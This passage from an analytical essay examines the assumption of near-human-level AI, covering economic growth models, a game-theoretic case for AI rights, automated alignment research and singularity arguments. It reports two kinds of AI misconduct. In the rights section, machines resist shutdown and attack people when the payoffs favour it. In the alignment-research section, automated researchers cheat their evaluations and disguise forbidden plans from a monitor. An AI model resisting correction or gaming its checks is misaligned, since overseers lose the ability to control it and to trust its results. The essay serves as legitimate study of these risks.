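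These objections count against inferring a sudden jump in output from the number of copies, but not against the number itself. They also become somewhat weaker over time, because managers can reorganise and factories can expand.

### What copies can do that employees can't

Counting copies as if they were employees also leaves out some of their advantages. Digital systems are easy to copy and move, and they take in information quickly. Genewein and colleagues list three further advantages: given more computing power, a system can think faster or pursue more lines of thought at once; it can hold and memorise far more; and its copies can share what they learn.

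Copying and sharing matter a great deal to an employer. Suppose an accountant needs a month to learn a company's books. Training a thousand human accountants takes a thousand months of paid time, but the company can train one machine in a month and then copy it 999 times. Similar copies working in different places can also pool what they learn by averaging the adjustments that training makes to each of them. But a copy may not learn to make good decisions from a record of what another copy saw and did, just as people can watch a lot of tennis without learning to play.

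All these advantages grow as computing power gets cheaper, so the gap between people and machines can widen even if a single copy, running at ordinary speed, never scores above a person on any test.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes as one another, a weakness that a human workforce mostly avoids. A misleading document that fools one copy will probably fool all the others, so agreement among a thousand copies provides much less assurance than agreement among a thousand people.

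The claim that machines could do the work of several hundred million people also holds for stronger machines, though there may not be several hundred million of them. If the stronger machine needs a hundred times as much computing power to run after the same amount of training, there is enough for only 3 million copies. But Karnofsky notes that a developer could run fewer copies of a larger model or more copies of a smaller one, and that the total productivity should be at least as high as that of several hundred million human-like copies. A developer who can still run the human-level version will switch to the stronger one only if it gets more done.

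### Hanson's economy of machine workers

Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what machine labour would do to growth and wages. The paper, from around the turn of the century, starts with a standard equation for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × C^γ.

Here Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, C is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as factories and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With α = 0.25, for example, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%.

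Hanson changes the standard equation by letting L be the number of human workers plus the number of machine workers, so one machine can replace one person. Companies buy no machines until one costs less than the person it would replace, and then they buy as many as they want.

He chose what he considered cautious numbers: α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with the human population growing by 1.5% a year, general technology improving by 1% a year, and computer prices halving every two years. That last figure is a continuous decline of about 34.7% a year. The yearly growth rate of output is then

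- **without machine workers:** (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%;
- **with machine workers:** (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%.

The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months for two reasons. First, labour used to grow only as fast as the population, but now it gets cheaper as fast as computers do, which makes the top of the fraction about five times larger. Second, companies used to be able to spend extra output on more factories and computers, but not on making more workers. Once they can manufacture machine workers too, reinvestment has about twice the effect, which is reflected in the bottom of the fraction.

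In Hanson's model, wages rise along with output per person until machine workers become worth buying, so a long history of rising wages is no evidence against the model. Once machines are worth buying, no company will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work, so wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. Hanson warns that they could drop below what a person needs to live on. People's total income could still rise quickly if they owned a constant share of the capital, including the machines.

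Hanson tried several variations. In one, some customers insist on being served by a person, so jobs only humans can do keep an exponent of 0.05. The doubling time is then 27 months instead of 18, and human wages keep rising with output. If machines take over jobs one type at a time, the change can still be quick. In one example, their share of job types rises from a quarter to three quarters in four years.

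*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments for growth on this scale and concludes that it is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. It lists regulation, physical bottlenecks, the speed of automation and the economic value of superhuman abilities as open questions. Hanson's equation leaves out the value of superhuman abilities because he assumes that machines are exactly as good as the people they replace.

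### A smarter worker in the same model

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) observes that Hanson's paper doesn't model an agent smarter than any existing human, or address whether such an agent could invent still smarter ones. He also says the paper is about computer emulations of scanned human brains, but Hanson mentions these as only one possible route to machine workers, and his equations don't depend on it.

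The model can easily include machines that are somewhat better than human workers. If each machine does the work of two people at the same price, companies switch to machines sooner. Human wages are then half what they would otherwise have been, because a person does only half as much work as a machine. The growth rate after the switch stays at 45%, since it depends on how quickly the price of machine labour falls, not on its starting price.

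If the machines keep improving, growth speeds up. If the amount of work that one machine can do also doubles every two years, the price of a given amount of machine labour falls by three quarters in that time instead of by half, and output grows by 83% a year, doubling every ten months. Better machine researchers might also speed up general technology. If general technology improved by 5% a year instead of 1%, while the machines stayed equal to people as workers, output would grow by 62% a year.

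So within the model, the predictions that growth will be at least this fast and that wages will fall still hold for stronger machines, but the prediction that growth will be 45% doesn't. These calculations treat a smarter machine as a larger quantity of ordinary labour. They don't cover a machine that could solve problems no number of people could solve, a gap Yudkowsky points out. Such a machine would need a different model.

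The more comforting conclusion, that people could live well on what they own, also assumes that Hanson's machines either belong to someone or repay the debts they owe for their own construction. Human-level machines might accept these terms for the same reason people keep contracts, which is that courts and police enforce them. A machine that courts and police couldn't compel would need some other reason.

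### A game between people and machines

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask what that reason might be. They consider AI systems that have goals partly in conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and have moderate power, meaning roughly human-level capabilities with wide margins on both sides. People can reliably control a low-power system, and a high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. A moderately powerful system might win a conflict with people but would take a risk by starting one.

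Under present law such a machine is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, the developer has a commercial reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. A machine that reasons strategically foresees this and has reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals once it is switched off or reprogrammed. Its resistance gives people a stronger motive to shut it down. Threatening to punish it does little to deter it, since it already expects to be switched off or reprogrammed.

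Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides will probably face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The following payoffs are invented, with the people's payoff first in each pair:

| | Machines keep the peace | Machines attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

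If the machines don't attack, people get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the machines attack, people get 1 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. People should therefore attack in either case, and by the same reasoning so should the machines. Each side then gets 1, when each would have had 3 if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein argue against using a right not to be shut down as a safety measure. People can't credibly promise to keep respecting the right as machines become more capable, and whether it would bring peace at all depends heavily on uncertain assumptions about the payoffs. The right also benefits one side only by harming the other about as much. A peace treaty is no better, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the destroyed side couldn't sue.

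### How contracts could change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose the right to make ordinary contracts instead. People might offer computing power that the machines can use for their own purposes, and the machines might offer a cure for a cancer. Each side would get something it values more than what it gives up. The machines would also need the right to own property, so they could keep what they earned, and the right to sue people who wronged them. Corporations already have these rights.

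Suppose trade in the invented game is worth 0.1 a month to each side and has a 2% chance each month of ending for some unrelated reason. On average, trade will last 50 months and be worth 5 in total to each side. Peace is now worth 3 + 5 = 8 to each side. Attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 4, because the attacker destroys its trading partner and gets no trade, so neither side gains by breaking the peace.

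Even with trade, mutual attack remains an equilibrium (an outcome that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone), because a side that expects to be attacked still gets 1 by fighting and 0 by not fighting. The game is now one of coordination, in which each side keeps the peace if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could help with this too, by giving both sides shared expectations about what each will do.

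They add that machines with property have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter them. Governments could then impose legal duties on them, for example against fraud and violence.

### When the machine no longer needs a partner

The argument works only while peaceful trade is worth more to the machines than an attack, and greater ability can change this by making attacks more valuable or trade less so. If the machines became strong enough that attacking a peaceful humanity was worth 9 to them instead of 4, they would do better to attack than to accept the 8 from peaceful trade. If people had so little to offer that trade was worth only 0.01 a month, peace would be worth 3.5 to the machines, less than the original 4 from attacking.

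Salib and Goldstein accept that high-power systems might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. But they argue that even very intelligent machines might stay in the moderate range of power for a long time because of comparative advantage. This is the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can do either 100 laboratory analyses or 10 translations, and a person can do either one analysis or one translation. The machine gives up 10 analyses for each translation it does, while the person gives up only one. If the machine gives a person 5 analyses for each translation, both are better off.

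This example assumes that the machine's time is scarce, but Karnofsky's argument suggests that it may not be. If another copy costs $1 an hour to run and can do 10 translations in that time, the machine won't pay a person more than 10 cents for one. This is Hanson's result about wages again, and the limit falls as computers get cheaper. Trade still benefits both sides, but by less and less, and the peace depends on the size of the benefit. People might have other things to sell, such as land and electricity, but a strong enough machine could simply take them.

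The bargain could break down while machines are still at human level if people expect them to become stronger. Suppose people foresee that in two years the machines will be strong enough to attack safely, and will do so. In the invented game, two years of trade are worth about 1.9 to people, who get nothing after that, while attacking now is worth 4. Salib and Goldstein's claim holds for a range of machine strength, and it is most secure when both sides expect the machines to stay in that range.

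### Handing over alignment research

Another proposal is to have human-level machines work out how to align stronger ones. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which would help align superintelligence. People continued to pursue the idea after the team broke up in May 2024.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. Agent 0 and a group of human researchers study how to align Agent 1 and estimate the probability that it is secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the estimate is low enough, Agent 1 joins the researchers and they turn to Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The hope is that each agent is close enough in ability to the next to handle the research on it. The near-human assumption thus applies at every step, with the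 previous machine in place of the human.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this idea at Anthropic. They picked ten known faults of language models, among them deception, making up facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Teams of five AI researchers, all running on the model Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time in a small open model. Each of them repeated the same cycle:

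1. Read a survey of the literature and the results that the others had posted.
2. Propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results.
3. Wait for an AI monitor to check the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the test data or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. Send it to a separate program for scoring, post the result and start again, for up to 48 hours.

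A method's score on a test is the share of the gap to 100% that it closes, so raising a model from 60% to 80% scores one half. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each fault and combined the scores by geometric mean, so a method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

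For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on another test that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods mostly still worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

### How good were the automated researchers?

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose their own methods, with up to eight hours for each. The 30 ideas they received covered seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The machines cost about $4 an hour and the people $150.

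The paper acknowledges that the comparison was uneven. The people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the machines could learn from each result. The machines' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it overstates their performance. Researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than the 28 volunteers. Still, giving the machines a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, so they don't seem to have lacked direction.

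The team's strength probably came partly from sharing. In a test on sycophancy, the team closed 23.3% of the gap with the shared forum and 17.1% without it, although Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once.

Chen and colleagues also examined records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39 of them. In 26 cases the AI researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others it had imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became the reported method for any fault. But the count includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and they note that their machines weren't trying hard to escape detection.

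Another experiment comes closest to the proposal because it used a weaker machine to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, and the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it worked on scores 158. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The early version had already received some training related to alignment, and the score covers only the ten faults.

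### Errors that nobody catches

The proposal faces a dilemma on harder problems. A machine that can work out how to align a superintelligence may itself be capable enough to do great harm if it isn't aligned. If people use a weaker machine, or don't trust the stronger one, they have to check the research themselves, which they may not be able to do.

Chen and colleagues largely avoided both difficulties. They chose faults that existing tests can measure, so nobody had to judge whether a method was convincing, and the models in their main experiments were small. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks that have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgement goes wrong in systematic ways, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a machine's behaviour in the outside world. Their argument doesn't require the machines to be dishonest, because training on human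 approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Machines also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test for hidden goals a file name that reveals the test to the model being tested.

Combining evidence is a particular problem because several studies may depend on the same assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next machine is equally likely to be safe or to be hiding its goals, and that it passes ten safety studies. A safe machine would always pass each study, and one hiding its goals would pass half the time. If the studies are independent, the probability that the machine is hiding its goals falls to 1 in 1,025, about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten depend on one assumption about how such machines work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that any machine would pass all ten if it is false. The probability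 is then about 9%. Anyone who treats the studies as independent will underestimate it about ninetyfold, even though each study's own calculations are correct.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model are likely to share more because they have the same training. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistaken assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that here, that experiment might be the release of a dangerous machine.

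The argument involves two machines, the researcher and the machine it studies, and either could be stronger than expected. A stronger researcher would presumably find methods that score at least as well, so that result should still hold. It would also be better at disguising a forbidden plan, and its reasoning might be harder to follow. A stronger machine under study might have faults that nobody has written a test for, and Chen and colleagues say that automated researchers would then have nothing to improve against. Their experiment with a two-point gap is encouraging for small steps between successive models, but it doesn't show that people could judge the results after many such steps, when both machines were far more capable than people.

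### Which conclusions carry upward?

Each of the four arguments supports one conclusion that also holds for stronger machines and another that may not. Assuming human-level machines is cautious for the first kind of conclusion. If machines no better than people could do the work of a whole workforce, the conclusion doesn't depend on anyone building better ones. The same assumption favours the second kind, because people have the best chance of checking a machine or offering it something useful when it isn't far ahead of them. An author who relies on the second kind should say how far ahead machines could get before the conclusion fails.

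| Argument | Carries upward | May fail for a stronger machine | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: copies | Machines could do the work of several hundred million people | There would be several hundred million copies | Each copy may cost more to run |
| Hanson: growth and wages | Within the model, growth of at least 45% a year and falling wages | People can live on what they own | Nobody may be able to enforce ownership |
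| Salib and Goldstein: rights | Machines could do people serious harm in a conflict | Contracts and property give machines a reason to keep the peace | Trade with people may be worth less than an attack |
| Chen and colleagues: alignment research | Machines could find training methods that improve scores on known faults | People can tell whether the next machine is safe | Some errors may escape human checks, and some faults may have no test |

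## How does the assumption differ from predicting a singularity?

The near-human assumption puts a machine's ability at or slightly above human level. People who predict a technological singularity claim that machine ability will rise faster and faster until it transforms human history. The two are easy to confuse because many arguments for a singularity begin with a machine at human level.

### Thorstad's three components

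The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, breaks the prediction into three components:

- **A quantity.** In the best-known version, this is the general intelligence of artificial agents that improve themselves.
- **Accelerating growth.** The quantity grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period.
- **A discontinuity.** Growth continues until it causes a fundamental break in human history. After that, our fate depends largely on how we interact with machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are.

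Someone who makes the near-human assumption asserts none of these. They need a measure of ability, because the gap Δ = M − H is meaningless without one, but they don't claim that M is growing. For example, a theorist can ask whether a law firm would replace its junior lawyers with human-level machines without explaining how the machines reached that level or what they will be like in ten years.

Growth claims also require a more informative measure of intelligence. To say that a machine has reached human level, we only need to rank machines and people, but to say that it is slightly above, we need some measure of distance. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out in *Artificial Intelligence* that a claim about proportionate growth requires more still, because it must make sense to call one system 1.1 times as intelligent as another. Such a claim is meaningless if levels of intelligence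 are only an order, like finishing places in a race.

### Good, Solomonoff and Vinge

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His argument starts from a machine far above the best human, so a theorist who assumes a machine at human level (Δ = 0) hasn't granted his first premise. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) notes that Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

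The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave dates for a series of milestones, which put human-level AI at roughly 2022 to 2076. The milestones in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* end with machines whose capacities are well beyond those of a single person. Solomonoff's argument about speed, unlike Good's, starts at parity. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while people design the chips, and that human-level machines then take over the work. Once the speed doubles, the machines think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

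2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times as fast, and only a day and a half of the four years is left.

These machines get faster but not necessarily more intelligent. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, though he adds that the two work well together. If each generation were also 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would exceed every finite level within the four years. But when the machines were 1,024 times as fast, they would be only 2.6 times as intelligent.

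The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in 1983. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected such intelligence to drive much faster progress, and saw no reason why that progress wouldn't include creating still more intelligent entities, even more quickly.

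### Authors who call parity a singularity

Writers have since given "singularity" several meanings. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense (ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences), a strict sense (speed and intelligence become infinite) and a core sense (Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite).

Under another definition, the singularity is the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that growth before that moment could be linear or slower. For example, a machine whose score rises by one point a year, from 95 to a human score of 100, reaches parity after five years without speeding up.

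If "singularity" means only that machines have surpassed human intelligence, a theorist who assumes a machine slightly above human level is assuming that the singularity has already happened. This is only a matter of vocabulary, because the theorist still makes no claim about dates or acceleration. Objections to accelerating growth don't apply to a singularity in this sense, since it doesn't require such growth.

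### What Chalmers adds to parity

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

His argument has three premises: there will be AI before long (the equivalence premise); if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise); and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise). By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research.

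The near-human assumption supposes that AI in Chalmers's sense exists, but leaves out the claim that it will. To get from there to superintelligence, a theorist has to add something at every step:

| Step | What someone who assumes parity must add |
|---|---|
| Predicting AI | reasons to think that people can build it and will do so within the stated time |
| From AI to AI+ | a method of building AI that also works above human level, and nothing that stops people or machines from using it |
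| From AI+ to AI++ | gains in intelligence that keep producing large enough gains in design ability, through enough generations, each of them quick |

The extension premise requires a method that engineers can develop further. For example, if they built a machine by copying every cell of a human brain, copying more accurately would only bring it closer to the original brain. Chalmers replies that such a machine could itself look for a better method.

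Chalmers bases the amplification premise on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent machines rises in proportion. If so, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on.

A machine "slightly above" human level already counts as AI+ if it is slightly better than the best human. A theorist who assumes such a machine has assumed what the extension premise was meant to establish, but the amplification premise is still a separate claim.

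### The growth equations

Let I be the intelligence of the best machine, on a scale where human level is 1, and let dI/dt be the rate at which it changes. If machines improve machines, this rate depends on I itself. In the simplest case, the two are proportional:

dI/dt = kI, which gives I = I₀e^(kt).

Here I₀ is the starting level and k is a constant. This is exponential growth. With I₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 a year, I reaches 2.7 after ten years and about 22,000 after a hundred. It eventually passes any finite level but never becomes infinite. Thorstad points out that exponential growth can be too slow to count as an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

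Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, for example

dI/dt = kI².

Dividing both sides by I² and integrating gives 1/I₀ − 1/I = kt, so

I = I₀ / (1 − kI₀t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kI₀), and I becomes infinite. With I₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 a year, this happens after ten years.

| Years | Exponential (kI) | Hyperbolic (kI²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
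| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |

The square comes from assuming that machines become easier to improve as they become more intelligent. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement is "optimization power" (the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality) divided by "recalcitrance" (the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires). If machines do the design work, optimization power grows in proportion to I. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance is constant. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls as 1/I.

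The near-human assumption sets the starting value, I₀ = 1 or slightly more, but gives no growth equation. It is compatible with both columns of the table and with a machine that never improves. Holding the gap fixed leaves growth out of the calculation without asserting that dI/dt = 0.

### Why growth comes in steps

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models expects a literal infinity. Those who use the models typically expect the equation to fit for a while and then fail, perhaps because intelligence approaches some ceiling. Ord also shows that intelligence can grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite. If dI/dt = I × log I, for example, intelligence (I) grows doubly exponentially but is finite at every date.

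Each step of a real feedback loop also takes time, because someone has to design, train and test the next machine before it can start work on its successor. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time and proves that intelligence can't become infinite by a finite date unless this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If a round can never take less than a week, there are at most about 520 rounds in ten years. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so the total is finite.

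This condition is hard to meet. In Solomonoff's series, the twentieth doubling would have to take about two minutes, including the design and manufacture of new chips. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would instead speed up for a time, settle into a fast exponential and finally level off.

Even infinitely many rounds of self-improvement wouldn't guarantee infinite intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) imagines a machine that keeps improving itself, but by half as much each time. If its intelligence starts at 1 and grows by ½, then ¼, then ⅛, it never gets past 2. On Solomonoff's timetable, the machine would complete infinitely many improvements in four years and end up only twice as intelligent.

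### Can rapid growth last?

Thorstad objects to the claim that acceleration will continue while intelligence grows by many orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. World population shows how extrapolating from accelerating growth can fail. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known hyperbolic model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations instead projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

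Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, respond by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change machines' abilities in ways that matter for safety.

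Ord gives an example of how little acceleration this might take. If machines made AI research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, even though the growth curve kept its shape.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) led to over forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, so the industry had to spend vastly more to keep chips improving on schedule. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so machine researchers would face it too.

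This history also undermines Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance falls. He asks readers to imagine that machines doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort going into them stayed roughly constant. But if that effort rose enormously, each improvement was getting harder to make.

Defenders can accept that ideas get harder to find and still predict explosive growth. Ord sets out a standard model in which A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of hardware:

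dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λ − β).

β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra research comes from extra researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but if λ is below 1, they make less than that because they partly duplicate one another's work. The right-hand side includes A because more efficient software lets the same hardware run more machine researchers.

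Growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the percentage growth rate by 1.23, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling multiplies the rate by 0.93. The outcome depends on the sizes of λ and β, so neither Thorstad's pond nor the defenders' equations settle the matter. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a similar condition for an economy with several sectors. In their model, automating research both offsets the diminishing returns and increases the benefit that each sector gets from the others' discoveries.

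But in Ord's example, the explosive growth is in efficiency. He calls the result a labour explosion and says it isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion. Every copy of the machine could stay exactly at human level while the number of copies grew rapidly. A theorist can therefore hold Δ at zero for each machine and still accept explosive growth in machine labour.

The size of λ depends partly on how useful extra copies are. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini imagined duplicating a talented engineer called Ava. He argued that every copy would be as good as the original, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept worse and worse candidates. A critic agreed that a few copies would help, but thought that a company made up only of Avas would have all her blind spots and no disagreements to correct them. Kirk-Giannini's confidence that extra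 copies would keep adding useful work assumes that the machine is as flexible as a human researcher. He therefore uses the near-human assumption as a premise and adds a claim about growth.

### Bottlenecks, limits and scales

A single slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine tenths of the work can speed up and the rest can't. The whole algorithm can then run at most ten times faster, however fast the nine tenths become. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physical limits matter too, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom.

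Physical limits rule out an infinite rise in intelligence, but not superintelligence. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics set limits but argues that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them. Bottlenecks are a better objection because they could stop growth much earlier. But even if they capped the overall speedup of AI research at tenfold, the field could still make a decade of progress in a year, as Ord describes.

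Thorstad also argues that intelligence has grown far more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits increased about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of five areas (chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reservoirs) in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

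For chess and Go, the gains are measured in Elo points, which Ord notes are on a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one. Walsh uses the same observation to argue against believers in the singularity, since exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure its logarithm. A logarithmic scale can't remove a true infinity, though, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

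Chalmers has given little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He cites Turing, whose design ability he says was only slightly greater than an average person's and yet led to the computer. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the beginning of the field, when the easy ideas had not been used up. He adds that many people more intelligent than Turing couldn't have done the same, so the example is about skill at design rather than intelligence.

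Bales and colleagues think the thesis is less outlandish than it looks. It can hold even if getting from each gain to the next takes years of trial and error, and it only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence. They judge that neither side has made a fully convincing case. That seems fair, because Thorstad's examples show how growth could stall, but not that it would stall before machines were far more intelligent than us.

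### Is human level a tipping point?

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that machines and humans would probably be roughly matched for only a short time before machines pulled far ahead. Walsh asks why anything special should happen when machines reach human intelligence. Human intelligence is one part of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and it isn't clear whether machines would have to pass the average person or the smartest person who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin showed that humans are less special than we thought, and Walsh expects AI to show that human intelligence is too.

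Some people answer that humans are special because only we can build machines that amplify our own intelligence. Walsh considers this circular because it assumes that people are clever enough to design a machine that can start a runaway process, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. He allows that there may be a tipping point at some other level of intelligence.

If there is a singularity, it probably has more to do with machines' skill at AI research than with their general intelligence. Bostrom's model includes a "crossover", the moment when machines contribute most of the effort to improve them. Large numbers of machines might reach it while each was still worse than a person at law or cooking. A single machine as good as a person at everything might make little difference, because it would be only one more researcher.

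Walsh's objection therefore counts against the claim that machines will quickly surpass us once they match us, but not against the near-human assumption, which doesn't require the pace of progress to change at human level.

### Rejecting the singularity and keeping the assumption

Machines would have to reach or jump past human-level intelligence before becoming far more intelligent than people, so evidence that they can never reach that level would count against a singularity. But they could reach human level, or go somewhat beyond it, and then improve slowly, so evidence against a singularity doesn't necessarily count against human-level machines. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years while arguing that a singularity was improbable.

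Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. His objections apply mainly to growth over many orders of magnitude. He says that diminishing research productivity may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. A theorist who assumes machines slightly above human intelligence goes about that far.

Some other objections do affect both ideas. If general intelligence is not a coherent concept, neither "human-level machine" nor "intelligence explosion" has a clear meaning. Thorstad sets this objection aside, but a theorist who assumes a near-human machine has to answer it by naming the tasks that matter.

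The assumption does not imply a singularity. A general machine at human level could do AI research, because people can, and it would presumably improve its successors, but runaway growth doesn't follow. People already have human-level intelligence and, as Walsh notes, they find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning in general. Runaway growth would also require research effort that grows faster than the difficulty of further improvement, a generation time that keeps shrinking, no lasting bottleneck, and owners who choose to use the machines this way. A person can accept the near-human assumption and reject any of these conditions.

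Some conclusions are harder to reach without predicting a singularity. Thorstad discusses arguments, such as Carlsmith's, that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without an intelligence explosion. If machines become powerful slowly, rivals have time to catch up and people have time to react, so it is harder to explain how one system could take control of the world. If the machines have only ordinary strengths, such as skill at hacking, money and social influence, anyone making such an argument has to show how these could together cause humans to lose control permanently. And if the danger is far off, today's safety methods may not suit the machines that arrive.

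## Would a machine at human level stay near it?

If machines keep improving, one that matches people today will be ahead of them later. "Slightly above human" would then describe a stage that machines pass through, and its length follows from a simple division:

time near human level = width of the range that counts as near ÷ rate of progress.

Suppose a machine gains 10 points a year on a test where the weakest person of interest scores 60 and the strongest scores 100. The machine takes four years to get from 60 to 100. If "slightly above" means up to 5 points above the strongest person, it stays in that range for another six months.

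### Forty-nine years of computer chess

Chess has the longest record of machines crossing the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by a group that researches the future of AI, takes this range to run from about 800 Elo points for a beginner to 2882, Magnus Carlsen's peak rating. A program from 1957 played at about 800, and the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 in 2006. Computers therefore needed about 49 years to cross the range and gained 43 points a year on average. (Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program has the higher rating.)

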